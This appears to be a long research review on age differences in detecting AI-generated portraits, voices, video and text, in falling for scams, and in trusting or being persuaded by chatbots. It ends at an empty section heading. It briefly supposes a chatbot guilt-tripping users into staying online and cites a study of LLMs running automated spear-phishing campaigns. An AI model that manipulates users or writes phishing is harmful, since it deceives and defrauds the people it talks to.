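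On average they got 85% right. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, give the results from the same experiment by decade of age:

| Age | Portraits judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 20s | 88.5% |
| 30s | 87.7% |
| 40s | 80.5% |
| 50s | 71.8% |
| 60s | 65.9% |

In a session of 20 portraits, a person in their twenties would get four or five more right than a person in their sixties. This gap is much larger than the one in the American headline experiments, where older adults did better by about one headline in 20. No age group leaned toward "real" or "AI", so the whole difference comes from how well people could tell the two apart, not from older participants being more trusting. The percentages correspond to a d′, a measure of this ability, of about 2.4 for people in their twenties and about 0.8 for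 people in their sixties.

Kim and Kim recruited volunteers through online communities and social media, and gave them a score and a playful title instead of payment. People in their sixties who find and finish such a quiz are probably more comfortable online than most people their age, so the gap in the general population could be wider. But the young volunteers may have been unusually keen on AI, which could mean the gap is narrower.

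The Careside's *AI Content Detection Study*, a company quiz, shows a similar pattern, with average scores of 79.8% at ages 18 to 29 and 65.5% at 65 and over. It deserves little weight because companies run surveys like this partly for publicity, and the scores depend heavily on which examples the company picked.

Portraits also seem to be the easiest kind of AI-made picture to recognize. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analyzed about 287,000 judgments from an online quiz in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* People were right 62% of the time, doing best with portraits and struggling with natural and urban landscapes. A 25-year-old who is good at spotting AI-made portraits may therefore do much worse with a fake picture of a flooded street.

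### Upbringing or eyesight?

Some details of Kim and Kim's results fit poorly with the idea that the age gap comes from upbringing. People in their twenties scored less than one percentage point higher than people in their thirties, who were born between about 1986 and 1995. If being born after 1997 made people especially good at spotting fakes, that difference should be larger. Accuracy starts to drop among people in their forties. That is close to where Prensky's critics put the start of the digital native generation, but many people also begin to need reading glasses at that age, so eyesight could also explain the drop.

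Accuracy also fell faster with age among people using phones than among those using computers. The drop was 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones, or about 24 points over 40 years, and 0.23 points per year on computers, or about 9 points over 40 years. Upbringing doesn't depend on the device, so the smaller age gap on bigger screens suggests that eyesight or viewing conditions play a part. But only 334 people used a computer, few of them over 40, and older people who take a quiz on a computer may be better with technology than those who tap a link on a phone.

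Eyesight is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men, and there is no obvious reason why women's eyes should age so much faster. Women's confidence in spotting AI-made pictures also fell more steeply with age than men's. Participants who reported encountering AI more often did better, but this accounted for only about a twentieth of the link between age and accuracy among phone users. Participants rated their own exposure on a five-point scale, so a better measure of experience might explain more.

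Older people can use AI models to help them spot AI-made images. When Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to AI models in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, better than people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-made portrait but also labeled 23% of the real photographs as AI-made, so a user would need to know which kind of error a given model tends to make.

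### Fakes that look more real than photographs

Both young and old did far worse with faces from another generator. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers in a brain scanner 80 faces, half of them AI-made. They analyzed ratings from 147 people, 61 aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89. Participants looked at each face for three seconds, then had three more to rate how likely it was to be real. The scale below runs from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), with 0 meaning undecided.

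| Average rating | Ages 18–37 | Ages 60–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| AI-made faces | 0.43 | 1.28 |

Both groups rated the AI-made faces as more real than the photographs, younger adults by 0.25 points and older adults by 1.11. Answering "undecided" all 80 times would have given a better score than either group's average. The younger adults had a limited advantage, since they were misled less. Both groups gave the real photographs almost the same rating, so the younger adults weren't more suspicious of faces in general.

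Slow responses can't easily explain the age difference. When someone failed to answer in time, the program recorded a 0, which would have pulled older adults' ratings toward the middle rather than toward "real", though time pressure may still have made their judgments worse. The difference is also hard to attribute to schooling, since the older group had almost two more years of education on average. They did better on tests of accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary, but that knowledge is probably of little use in judging a stranger's face. The younger group did much better on tests that require quick thinking about unfamiliar material.

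Washburn and colleagues suggest that AI-made faces look real because they are average. A generator tends to reproduce the most common features of the photographs it learned from, and people find a typical face familiar. Older people rely more on familiarity in general, which could explain why they were fooled more. *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults* (2025) offers some indirect support. In its experiment, younger adults remembered associations with real faces better than those with artificial ones, while older adults remembered both about equally well. The brain scans offered less support. The anterior insula, a region involved in noticing untrustworthy faces, responded less to artificial faces than to real ones, but this difference was no larger in older people.

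The fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generator from around 2020. Social media users in 2026 are more likely to see pictures from newer systems that work from a written description, and the results may not apply to those. The StyleGAN2 fakes weren't necessarily easy to spot, though, because the researchers threw out pictures with obvious flaws and the generator was trained on the same collection of photographs that supplied the real faces. Kim and Kim's participants, by contrast, often said they had looked at texture or noticed that a portrait resembled a painting, and phone users who mentioned these signs did better. If younger people's advantage comes from recognizing the look of particular generators, it could disappear once companies get rid of that look.

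An earlier experiment with StyleGAN2 faces found hardly any age difference. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) tested people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022. Average accuracy with faces was between 46% and 50%, no better than guessing. The most noticeable age trend was in Germany, where estimated accuracy fell from 47% among the youngest adults to 44% among the oldest. Frank and colleagues scored each answer only as right or wrong, whereas Washburn and colleagues also used how sure people were. That may partly explain why Washburn and colleagues found a larger gap, since right-or-wrong scoring treats an older person who is certain that a fake is real the same as a younger person who makes the same mistake hesitantly.

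### Children

The youngest digital natives do worse than young adults. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 128 short texts, objects, artworks and faces to 37 children aged 6 to 10 and asked whether a "SmartBot" or a teacher had made each one. The children knew that exactly half came from the SmartBot. They got 49% right, while 49 adults aged 18 to 34 got 59%.

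Children were most accurate with pictures of objects (54%) and least accurate with faces (43%, below the 50% expected from guessing). The AI-made faces again came from StyleGAN2, and the children often mistook them for photographs.

Both groups had grown up with digital technology, and the group that started using it earlier did worse. Maturity is the most likely explanation, although 10-year-olds did no better than 6-year-olds. Experience with devices doesn't seem to have made up for being less mature, since children who used devices more at home scored lower. These results need repeating because only 37 children took part, most of them from well-off families near one American university.

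The children's 49% cannot fairly be compared with the 65.9% that people in their sixties scored in Kim and Kim's experiment, because the two groups judged different material from different generators. Direct comparisons of age groups are rare. *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (2026), which compares children with older adults, notes that little research has examined whether older people can reliably recognize AI-made images.

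### Voices

People who are good at spotting AI-made faces may not be good at spotting AI-made voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on both tasks in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. The AI-made faces came from Adobe Firefly, a newer type of generator than StyleGAN2. The AI-made voices were clones, which a program makes by copying a particular speaker's voice from a recording. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once.

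Participants classified 65% of the faces correctly but only 54% of the voices, slightly better than guessing. Accuracy on faces explained about 2% of the variation in accuracy on voices, and the link fell just short of statistical significance. There was no sign of the general ability to recognize AI-made content that some people attribute to the young.

However, the experiment may understate the link between skill with voices and skill with faces. When nearly everyone is close to guessing on the voices, their scores differ mostly by luck, which is unrelated to skill with faces. A test with easier voices could show a stronger link. Ivory and colleagues accept that their design may partly explain why they found no link.

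Participants who felt sure about faces also felt sure about voices, and average confidence was about the same on both tasks despite the large difference in accuracy. They were more confident when they judged faces correctly, but their confidence about voices did not predict whether they were right. So a young adult who has rightly learned to trust their judgment of pictures may trust their judgment of voices too much.

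Ivory and colleagues left out people over 30 to avoid the effects of hearing loss and cognitive aging, so their results can't show whether younger people do better than older people. Frank and colleagues compared adults of different ages, using answers from 2,609 people who each judged voices, faces or news articles. In Germany, estimated accuracy with voices fell from 69% among the youngest adults to 51% among the oldest. In the United States and China, age made little difference, and average accuracy was only 51% to 52%.

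The German result is probably due to poor fakes. According to Frank and colleagues, the German AI-made voices sounded noisier and more "robotic" than the others. Younger listeners noticed this, but the oldest mostly didn't. When the fakes were good, nobody noticed, whatever their age. The researchers conclude that age and education matter only while AI-made media are still of lower quality.

In Kim and Kim's study of portraits, however, ChatGPT-4o's pictures were harder to recognize than Imagen 3's, and accuracy fell more steeply with age for ChatGPT-4o's, by 0.76 points a year against 0.48 among phone users. So a better fake can widen the gap between younger and older people as long as young people still recognize it most of the time, but the gap disappears once they too have to guess. Together, these results suggest that young people's advantage is largest for fakes of middling quality,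 and that improvements in a generator may first increase it and then eliminate it.

Voice clones may already be near that point. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified AI-made voices only about 60% of the time. When they heard a clone and the real speaker, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. A caller who pretends to be someone's grandson depends on this second kind of mistake. Washburn and colleagues mention some evidence that older adults have more trouble with AI-made audio than younger ones, but that doesn't show that a 25-year-old can rely on hearing the difference.

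### Video and writing

AI-made video has improved so quickly that older experiments are a poor guide to it. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge real clips and clips from recent generators, including Google's Veo 3. Participants got 60% right overall, but their success depended on how the researchers had made the clip:

| Type of clip | Judged correctly |
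|---|---|
| A still picture that AI set in motion | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| Real footage that AI extended beyond its original frame | 49% |
| Video that AI made from a written description | 43% |

People judged more than half of the clips in the last group to be real. An overall score for video therefore depends on the mix of clips, and two experiments with different mixes could easily lead to different conclusions about age.

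This may be one reason research on age and video is inconclusive. Washburn and colleagues cite a recent overview that found no consistent relationship between age and the ability to detect deepfake videos. They note that most of this research was not designed to compare age groups, and some of it included few older people. They also cite an experiment in which older adults had more difficulty. Younger people's large advantage with portraits probably extends to video at least in part, but nobody has yet shown this as clearly.

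There is less reason to expect younger people to be better at spotting AI-written text, because it has no odd textures to notice and eyesight hardly matters. Frank and colleagues used short news articles, some from public broadcasters and some written by GPT-3 from a real headline and summary. Average accuracy was between 52% and 54% in the three countries. The clearest age trend was in China, where estimated accuracy fell from 53% among the youngest to just over 50% among the oldest. GPT-3 was much weaker than the chatbots of 2026, so a test using current models would probably be harder.

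*Generation Z's Ability to Discriminate Between AI-generated and Human-Authored Text on Discord* (Ramu, Jain and Jain, 2024) tested 335 people aged 13 to 23 on material closer to their daily lives. Participants came from a community for young people interested in science on Discord, a messaging platform popular with gamers and students. Of these participants, 85% said they had used AI and at least roughly understood how it worked. Each participant read ten chat-style messages about hobbies and decided whether a person or ChatGPT had written each one.

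The participants could not tell AI-written messages from human ones. They recognized about half of the AI-written messages and only around 40% of the human ones (the paper's breakdowns give slightly different totals), so they mistook most of the human writing for AI. They seem to have been suspicious without being good at detection, which in real life means accusing people of using a chatbot when they haven't.

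*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), a study of trust in chatbots, cites this experiment as evidence that the ability improves with age, because older and college-level participants were more accurate. They were more accurate on average, but Ramu and colleagues found that the differences by age and education were not statistically significant. Only 11 participants were over 18, too few to show how young adults compare with teenagers. The experiment also had no older group, so it shows that these digital natives did badly, but not whether their parents would do better.

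### Scam messages

To spot a scam, people need to recognize that a message is trying to trick them. Knowing whether AI wrote it does not help much, because banks can use AI to write honest emails and criminals were writing scam messages long before chatbots existed.

Most experiments deal with phishing, in which someone poses as a trusted sender to get people to click a link or hand over information. In field experiments, researchers send participants harmless imitation phishing emails without telling them which emails are part of the test, and record who clicks. According to *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, such experiments have consistently found that vulnerability rises with age.

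Laboratory results are mixed. The same paper describes an experiment in which people rated how suspicious emails were, and older participants were worse at telling phishing emails from safe ones. In another experiment, people sorted emails into "legitimate" and "phish", and older participants caught more of the phishing. In a third, people browsed a mix of safe and fake websites, and young adults were more likely to give away sensitive information.

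Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers measured detection, since a person can catch more phishing just by distrusting every email. *Spot the Scam* (2026) was an experiment on scam emails with younger and older adults. Brief training made people more cautious but no better at telling scam emails from legitimate ones.

Participants in a laboratory study know that some of the emails are fake, and their only task is to find them. At home, a phishing email arrives among ordinary messages, when people are often thinking about other things. Older people may know what phishing looks like but not think of it at that moment. Field experiments are closer to real life, so their results deserve more weight on the question of who is likely to click.

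Clicks are also an imperfect measure, because people can only click on links in emails they open. A 20-year-old who ignores their inbox for weeks avoids email phishing without needing to recognize it, but might fall for a fake job offer in a messaging app. A fair comparison would send each age group scams through the channels it uses.

Young adults may find phishing easier to recognize than AI-made faces, as people in general seem to. Participants in *Framing digital inauthenticity* judged both and did worse with the faces. Success with faces was linked to gender, understanding of risk and the habit of checking one's first answer, which a person can have or lack at any age.

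AI has changed phishing mainly by making it easy to write a convincing message for one particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a test in which software used public information about the recipients to write the emails. Of those who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The figure was 56% for emails that a person had helped the software to write and 12% in the control group.

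Attackers can therefore get expert results without an expert's help. It is unclear which age group this hurts more. Younger people may lose an advantage if they have mostly learned to recognize clumsy mass emails. Older people may have more public information for the software to use, such as a long career history, or less if they have stayed off social media. The field experiments that found older people more vulnerable can't settle the question because they mostly predate this kind of automation.

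### Who loses money to fraud

Fraud statistics seem to avoid the artificiality of experiments because they concern real scams and losses. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, received more than 2.4 million fraud reports from the public, and consumers lost nearly $8.8 billion, according to figures quoted in *Spot the Scam*. The median loss was $1,000 for people aged 70 and over and $550 for young adults.

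FTC summaries have repeatedly shown that among people who report a fraud, those in their twenties are more likely than those in their seventies to say they lost money, but older people's losses are larger. Neither figure measures how susceptible people are, though news articles have used the first to argue that the young are now the easier targets and the second to argue the opposite.

The share of scam reports that involve a loss depends on how often people report scams that failed. If 100 younger people and 100 older people lose money to scams, and all of them report it, the same number in each group have been fooled. But if another 100 younger people and 300 older people report scams they saw through, half of the younger people's reports will involve a loss, compared with a quarter of the older people's. Retired people with time to report every suspicious phone call can therefore make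 their age group look more careful even if it isn't.

The median loss is also a poor measure of how easily people are fooled. It covers only people who lost money, and older people often have more savings to lose. Scammers may also ask them for more. If a 75-year-old loses $1,000 and a 22-year-old loses $550, the 22-year-old may have been just as easy to fool and have lost everything in the account.

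To compare how susceptible different age groups are to scams, researchers would need to know how many scams of each kind reached each group, and how many victims never noticed or were too embarrassed to tell anyone. Complaints to a government agency don't contain this information, so it is not surprising that research hasn't settled the question. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) note in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that the news media overwhelmingly present older people as the typical victims of fraud, but researchers have not agreed that they are victimized more.

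The statistics are even less informative about AI. ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to have contributed much to that year's losses. Later reports have a more lasting weakness because victims rarely know how a scammer produced a message. Someone who gets a well-written email from someone posing as their bank can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and someone who hears what sounds like a nephew's voice on the phone may believe for months that the nephew really called. When victims do report the fraud, they describe only an email or a phone call. An experiment that sent harmless AI-written scams to people of all ages, through the apps they normally use, would reveal more about who falls for them than counting complaints would.

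## Are young adults more skeptical of chatbots than older adults?

The best evidence for the digital native idea comes from an American experiment that Cohn and colleagues published in July 2026. Adults in Generation Z found a supposed chatbot less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than the average participant did. If young adults start out doubting what chatbots tell them, they may be harder to mislead. But survey results conflict on whether young adults trust chatbots less than older adults do, and young adults certainly use them more.

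### Twenty scripted answers

The participants were 1,485 English-speaking adults in the United States, with 352 to 380 in each of four generations. The researchers told them they would interact with a system that could answer questions about work, health and general facts. Participants clicked a button to send a ready-made question, such as what temperature to cook chicken to, watched three dots for a second and a half, and then saw an answer. The answers were scripted, and no large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, was involved.

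Everyone got the same 20 answers, four each on cooking, travel, careers, health and medication. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and about half of the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was and how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong. They also said whether they would check it against another source.

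At the end they rated the system's trustworthiness and placed it on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like and unconscious to conscious. The five ratings add up to an anthropomorphism score, out of 25, that measures how much they attributed human qualities to the system.

The table compares each generation with the average of all four. The last two rows give odds ratios, where 1 is average and lower numbers mean lower ratings.

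| | Generation Z (18–26) | Millennials (27–42) | Generation X (43–57) | Baby boomers (58–77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, in points | −1.14 | +0.46 | no clear difference | +0.47 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.64 | no clear difference | 1.24 | no clear difference |
| Accuracy of the answers | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

A value of 0.64 means that if half of all participants rated the system above a given point on the trustworthiness scale, about 39% of Generation Z would have done so. That is a real difference, but many young adults trusted the system and many older ones didn't.

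Half of the Generation Z participants were Hispanic, compared with 5% of baby boomers, and 71% were women, compared with 54%. Generation Z still scored lower in all three rows after the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender. Of the five scales that make up the human-likeness score, only consciousness still showed a clear difference after this adjustment. Although the experiment did not test this, seeing chatbots as less conscious could protect young adults from some kinds of manipulation, since a chatbot that makes people feel guilty for logging off should have less effect on someone who is sure it has no feelings.

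Growing up with technology does not by itself explain the accuracy ratings. Millennials, many of whom grew up with the internet, gave the answers the highest ratings. Baby boomers, who did not, rated them almost as low as Generation Z did, although they found the system more human-like than average.

Cohn and colleagues found that generation predicted several ratings, including accuracy, better than age in years did. They say their results fit the theory that shared experiences shape each generation. However, their age model assumed a straight-line relationship, while their generation model allowed ratings to rise and fall across four groups. If ratings did rise and fall with age, the generation model would fit better, whether upbringing or stage of life caused the pattern. Because everyone took part at about the same time, the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

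Hearing the voice raised the human-likeness score by about half a point and made people rate the answers as more accurate, even though the words were identical. This was the closest the experiment came to testing manipulation, because a pleasant voice is no evidence that an answer is right. The researchers found no sign that the voice influenced Generation Z's ratings, or any other generation's, less than the rest. Whether the system called itself "I" made no difference to these ratings.

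### Which answers people would check

Age made no overall difference to whether people intended to check an answer, once the researchers accounted for how accurate and risky each person thought the answer was. But the effect of age varied by subject. For roughly every 18 years of age, the odds of being more willing to check rose by 40% for medication and 15% for health, and fell by 24% for cooking, 11% for travel and 9% for careers.

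Younger adults were more inclined than older adults to look up how much a dash of salt is, but less inclined to look up the dose of an antibiotic. Cohn and colleagues point out that people over 60 often have a health condition and take several medications, so they have more reason to worry about errors. That explanation is sensible, but young adults' general distrust still did not make them more careful where a wrong answer could do the most harm. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and people who say they would check something often don't.

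### Whether it seemed like a person

The researchers also asked participants to write a sentence on whether the system was like a real person. They analyzed 400 of these replies, 100 from each generation. Half came from people who had rated the system low on human-likeness and half from people who had rated it high.

About half of the replies mentioned the chatbot's conversational style, and about a quarter mentioned the quality of its answers. Another quarter were based on general beliefs about technology that had little to do with the conversation. One Generation Z participant wrote that "robots and AI will never be conscious like the children of God", and another believed that all AI systems had once had a human brain.

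Younger adults were more likely than older adults to mention the quality of the answers, which suggests that some paid attention to the content. But Generation Z participants who found the system unlike a person were especially likely to appeal to fixed beliefs. Deciding in advance that machines can't be trusted is a form of response bias.

### All the answers were meant to be accurate

The experiment could not show whether Generation Z was better at spotting bad answers, because the researchers had tried to make every answer accurate and unbiased. Generation Z's lower ratings would count as mistakes, as would low ratings on a test that used only true headlines.

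That may be a little unfair to them, because some of the answers were poor. When asked whether an educational administrator would earn enough, the system replied that pay varied greatly and that this suggested many opportunities for advancement, which doesn't follow. A critical reader could reasonably have marked that answer down. We can't tell whether young adults did, because the published results don't compare the generations answer by answer.

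The experiment also involved no attempt to persuade anyone and no real conversation, so participants could not reveal something about themselves and get a reply that took it into account, as people often do with chatbots. Participants needed previous experience with voice technology, which excluded older people who had never used it.

The data are older than the publication date suggests. They come from a larger sample of 2,165 people, which *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) had already analyzed without comparing age groups. Neither paper gives the dates of the experiment, but it probably took place in 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for about a year at most. The manuscript of *Believing Anthropomorphism* is marked as received in January 2024, and people born in 1997, the first year of Generation Z, turned 26 in 2023. The youngest participants were about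 17 when ChatGPT appeared, whereas people who turned 18 in 2026 were about 14, so today's youngest adults may feel differently.

The 2026 paper's table of participants also contains an obvious error, giving the Millennials' average age as 24.7 when the youngest was 27. This may be a misprint for 34.7, which would not affect the results. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), another version of the paper, reports the same pattern for Generation Z in its abstract, but gives 1,530 participants and slightly different age ranges.

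### Earlier studies disagree

Cohn and colleagues also list earlier studies of age and trust in technology:

| Technology | Ages compared | Younger people's trust, as listed |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa | 13–24 and 40–60 | Higher |
| Chatbots that store personal data | 18–34 and 45 or over | Higher |
| Automation in several areas of life | averages of 19 and 71 | Lower |
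| A virtual assistant that showed emotion | averages of 24 and 66 | Lower |
| A computerized clinician | averages of 18 and 72 | Lower |
| A customer service chatbot | 17–28 and 29–39 | Lower |
| Self-driving cars | 18–51 and 65–87 | Lower |

Two of these entries are misleading. The one on chatbots that store data refers to *Privacy Concerns in Chatbot Interactions*, for which Belen Saglam, Nurse and Hodges (2021) surveyed 491 British adults. People over 45 worried more about what would happen to their personal information, but the researchers did not ask whether participants believed what chatbots told them. They did ask what would make people trust a chatbot. Those under 45 gave more weight to its friendliness and to whether it had a picture, neither of which is a good guide to whether its advice is sound.

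The paper's entry on self-driving cars is wrong about overall trust and contradicts the paper's own text. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) found no significant difference in average trust between 86 younger and 52 older adults, but the younger adults lowered their trust more when the car failed.

Newer surveys also disagree. *Generative AI use before medical visits* found that among Polish social media users who had used AI for health questions, average trust in it was 4.1 out of 5 at ages 18 to 24 and 1.8 at 65 and over. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found no significant age difference in trust, although 84% of its younger participants had used a language model, compared with 12% of its older ones.

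*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among people who used chatbots equally often, the odds of trusting chatbots about elections, law and health were 12% to 14% higher for each extra decade of age. This agrees with the American experiment. But regular use was the strongest predictor of trust, and younger adults used chatbots more, so they may not be less trusting overall.

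Comparing people with the same habits may also make young adults look more skeptical than they are. A 75-year-old who doesn't use chatbots may never have thought of trying one, while a 22-year-old who doesn't use them has probably had plenty of chances and is more likely to have decided against them. Young people who rarely use chatbots would then be an unusually distrustful group.

The British results also cast doubt on one explanation for Generation Z's skepticism. Cohn and colleagues suggest that young adults may have had more exposure to AI and so know more about its errors and biases, but they did not measure participants' AI use. If exposure generally made people skeptical, regular users should trust chatbots less than other people do, but in Britain they trusted them more.

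### Distrustful but frequent users

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. The figures below are shares of everyone in each age group, including people who never use chatbots.

| | Ages 18–29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 66% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 7% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 20% | 2% |
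| Use them for medical advice | 27% | 11% |
| Use them to get news | 15% | 8% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years | 48% | 35% |

Young adults are the most pessimistic age group about AI and use chatbots far more than people over 65. The gap in pessimism is partly due to uncertainty among older adults, since 21% of the oldest group were unsure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of the youngest. Pessimism about AI also doesn't imply skepticism of chatbots, since someone who expects AI to destroy jobs can still believe what a chatbot tells them about a rash.

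Different rates of chatbot use explain some of the age gaps, but not the one in emotional support. Among Americans who use chatbots, the figures imply that about 30% of those under 30 turn to them for emotional support, compared with about 9% of those 65 and over. Older users seem at least as willing as younger ones to ask for medical advice, at about 48% compared with 41%.

The young adults who distrust chatbots and those who rely on them may be different people. A third of adults under 30 don't use chatbots, and many of the pessimists may be among them. Pew's published age breakdown doesn't show how much pessimists and users overlap.

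The same person can also distrust a chatbot and rely on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. A student may say that chatbots often make things up and still copy an answer because checking it would take an hour. A lonely person may doubt that a chatbot understands them but talk to it anyway because their friends are asleep.

In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) studied 1,343 people in seven countries who already turned to chatbots for emotional support. In some groups, trust did not predict how often people used chatbots, but practical benefits such as having someone to talk to at any hour without being judged did. Older adults were the age group that showed this pattern. The study therefore shows that people can rely on a chatbot without trust playing much part, but it does not show that this explains young adults' reliance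 on chatbots.

Reliance on chatbots probably affects how well people recognize manipulation more than stated trust does. A chatbot has more chances to influence someone who talks to it every day, and a person who asks it for comfort usually isn't checking the reply for manipulative tactics. Distrust reported in a survey offers little protection if the person forgets it during the conversation.

### Distrusting the right answers

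As with headlines, distrust of a chatbot helps people recognize errors only if they mainly distrust its wrong answers. The self-driving car experiment tentatively suggests that younger adults' distrust may be selective in this way. Participants read eight short stories about a journey, and in half of them the car failed, for instance by driving into a closed road. Younger adults responded more strongly to these failures, as we would expect if their trust depended more on performance. But the statistical evidence was modest, and a car hitting a row of traffic cones is hard to miss, whereas a chatbot's mistake can look exactly like a correct answer.

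Denecke and Gabarron (2026) came closer to the right test in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people, mostly in Europe, 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot. They had classified ten as accurate and five as inaccurate, though no clinician checked the classification. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Still, depending on the piece, 11% to 36% of participants thought the inaccurate advice was accurate.

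The researchers found no link between age and how much people trusted the advice overall. They did not report whether younger or older participants were better at telling good advice from bad. With only 14 participants aged 18 to 24 and 19 aged 55 or over, they would have had trouble detecting such a difference unless it was large.

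## Are younger people harder for a chatbot to persuade?

Someone can distrust chatbots and still change their mind when one makes a good case, so surveys of trust can't show who is easier to persuade. A better test is to have a chatbot argue with people of different ages and measure how far their opinions move. In one small experiment in Japan, students' opinions tended to move less than those of people over 65, though the difference could be due to chance. Much larger experiments show that chatbots can shift adults' opinions a good deal, but they mainly compared chatbots and methods of persuasion, so they provide little evidence about age.

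### Students and over-65s on the trolley problem

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, by Kou Tamura and colleagues at Kobe University, compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, saving the five means pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Participants rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate", then reported how confident they were and how difficult they found the decision.

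They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing arguments against their decision, read them aloud, and rated the sacrifice again. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for logical arguments from five perspectives, without emotional appeals.

Either result was plausible beforehand. Older people often save mental effort for things that matter to them, so they might not engage with a long argument about a trolley problem. But they also use outside aids such as reminders more, and might leave some of the reasoning to the chatbot. Tamura and colleagues predicted that older adults would change their minds more.

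| Reversed their judgment | Ages 19–28 | Ages 65–83 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 37% |

Older adults reversed more often in both dilemmas, but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The researchers also measured how far ratings moved, even when they stayed on the same side of the scale. Older adults' ratings moved significantly further than students' in the switch dilemma and about as far in the footbridge dilemma.

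The experiment was too small to show whether younger people are harder to persuade. The researchers estimated that a sample of this size could reliably detect an age difference only if one group's odds of reversing were about 3.5 times the other's. In the raw figures, older adults' odds were about 2.1 times the students' in the switch dilemma and 1.4 times in the footbridge dilemma. Real differences of this size could easily go undetected, but the differences in the raw figures could also be due to chance.

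Older adults changed their judgments more often than the students, which is a little surprising because they were surer of their first judgments. In the switch dilemma they rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5, against the students' 2.9, and people who felt surer were less likely to reverse. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, perceived difficulty, intelligence, trust in AI and experience with language models, older adults' odds of reversing in that dilemma were 4.6 times the students'. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 15.5, so the true ratio could be modest or very large. In the footbridge dilemma the adjusted ratio was 1.2, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.0.

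Participants had also taken a standard intelligence test. In the footbridge dilemma, the older adults who reversed their judgment had scored lower on nine of the test's ten parts than those who didn't. Perhaps some of them had trouble keeping their own reasons in mind while reading five opposing ones. But the researchers found no such link among older adults in the switch dilemma, or among students in either dilemma. They also had not preregistered the study, which would have meant publicly committing to their analyses beforehand. Because the link appeared in only one of four comparisons, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

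### Other explanations for the age difference

Older adults may have changed their judgments more in the switch dilemma because the argument appealed to them more, rather than because they are easier to persuade in general. About two thirds of participants first approved of pulling the switch, so most participants read an argument against it, which often appealed to moral duties and rules. Earlier research has found that older adults give such considerations more weight than younger adults do. In the footbridge dilemma, most participants first disapproved of pushing the man, so they read an argument for saving more lives, and the age difference was small.

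Everyone in the experiment read a counterargument, so we also can't tell how many people would have changed their answers just from being asked a second time. Someone who hesitates between "somewhat inappropriate" and "somewhat appropriate" may pick differently each time. If older adults answered less consistently than students, they would have reversed more often even if ChatGPT had persuaded nobody. A control group that answered twice without reading a counterargument would have shown how much of the difference came from inconsistent answers.

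The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of growing up with technology. Every younger participant was at university, and nobody was between 29 and 64, so the results can't show whether a 45-year-old would respond more like a student or a retired person. The older group was unusually able for its age, with an average IQ of 116, so the experiment may understate how easily a chatbot could persuade older people in general. Any real difference could be due to aging, in which case today's students will become easier to persuade as they get older.

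Unfamiliarity with language models may also explain the difference. Few of the older adults had used one, while most of the students had, and someone who has never seen a machine produce five tidy arguments in seconds may find it more authoritative. The researchers tried to rule this out by adjusting for experience. However, only nine older adults had used a language model and only nine students had not. The adjustment depends heavily on those 18 people, because everyone else was either an older adult without experience or a student with it.

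If unfamiliarity with chatbots explains the age difference, the difference should shrink as older people get used to them, and a few weeks of practice might help older people as much as growing up online would have. An experiment could test this by giving some people over 65 a chatbot to use for a month before one tries to persuade them, and comparing them with others the same age who weren't given one.

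### Why large experiments say little about age

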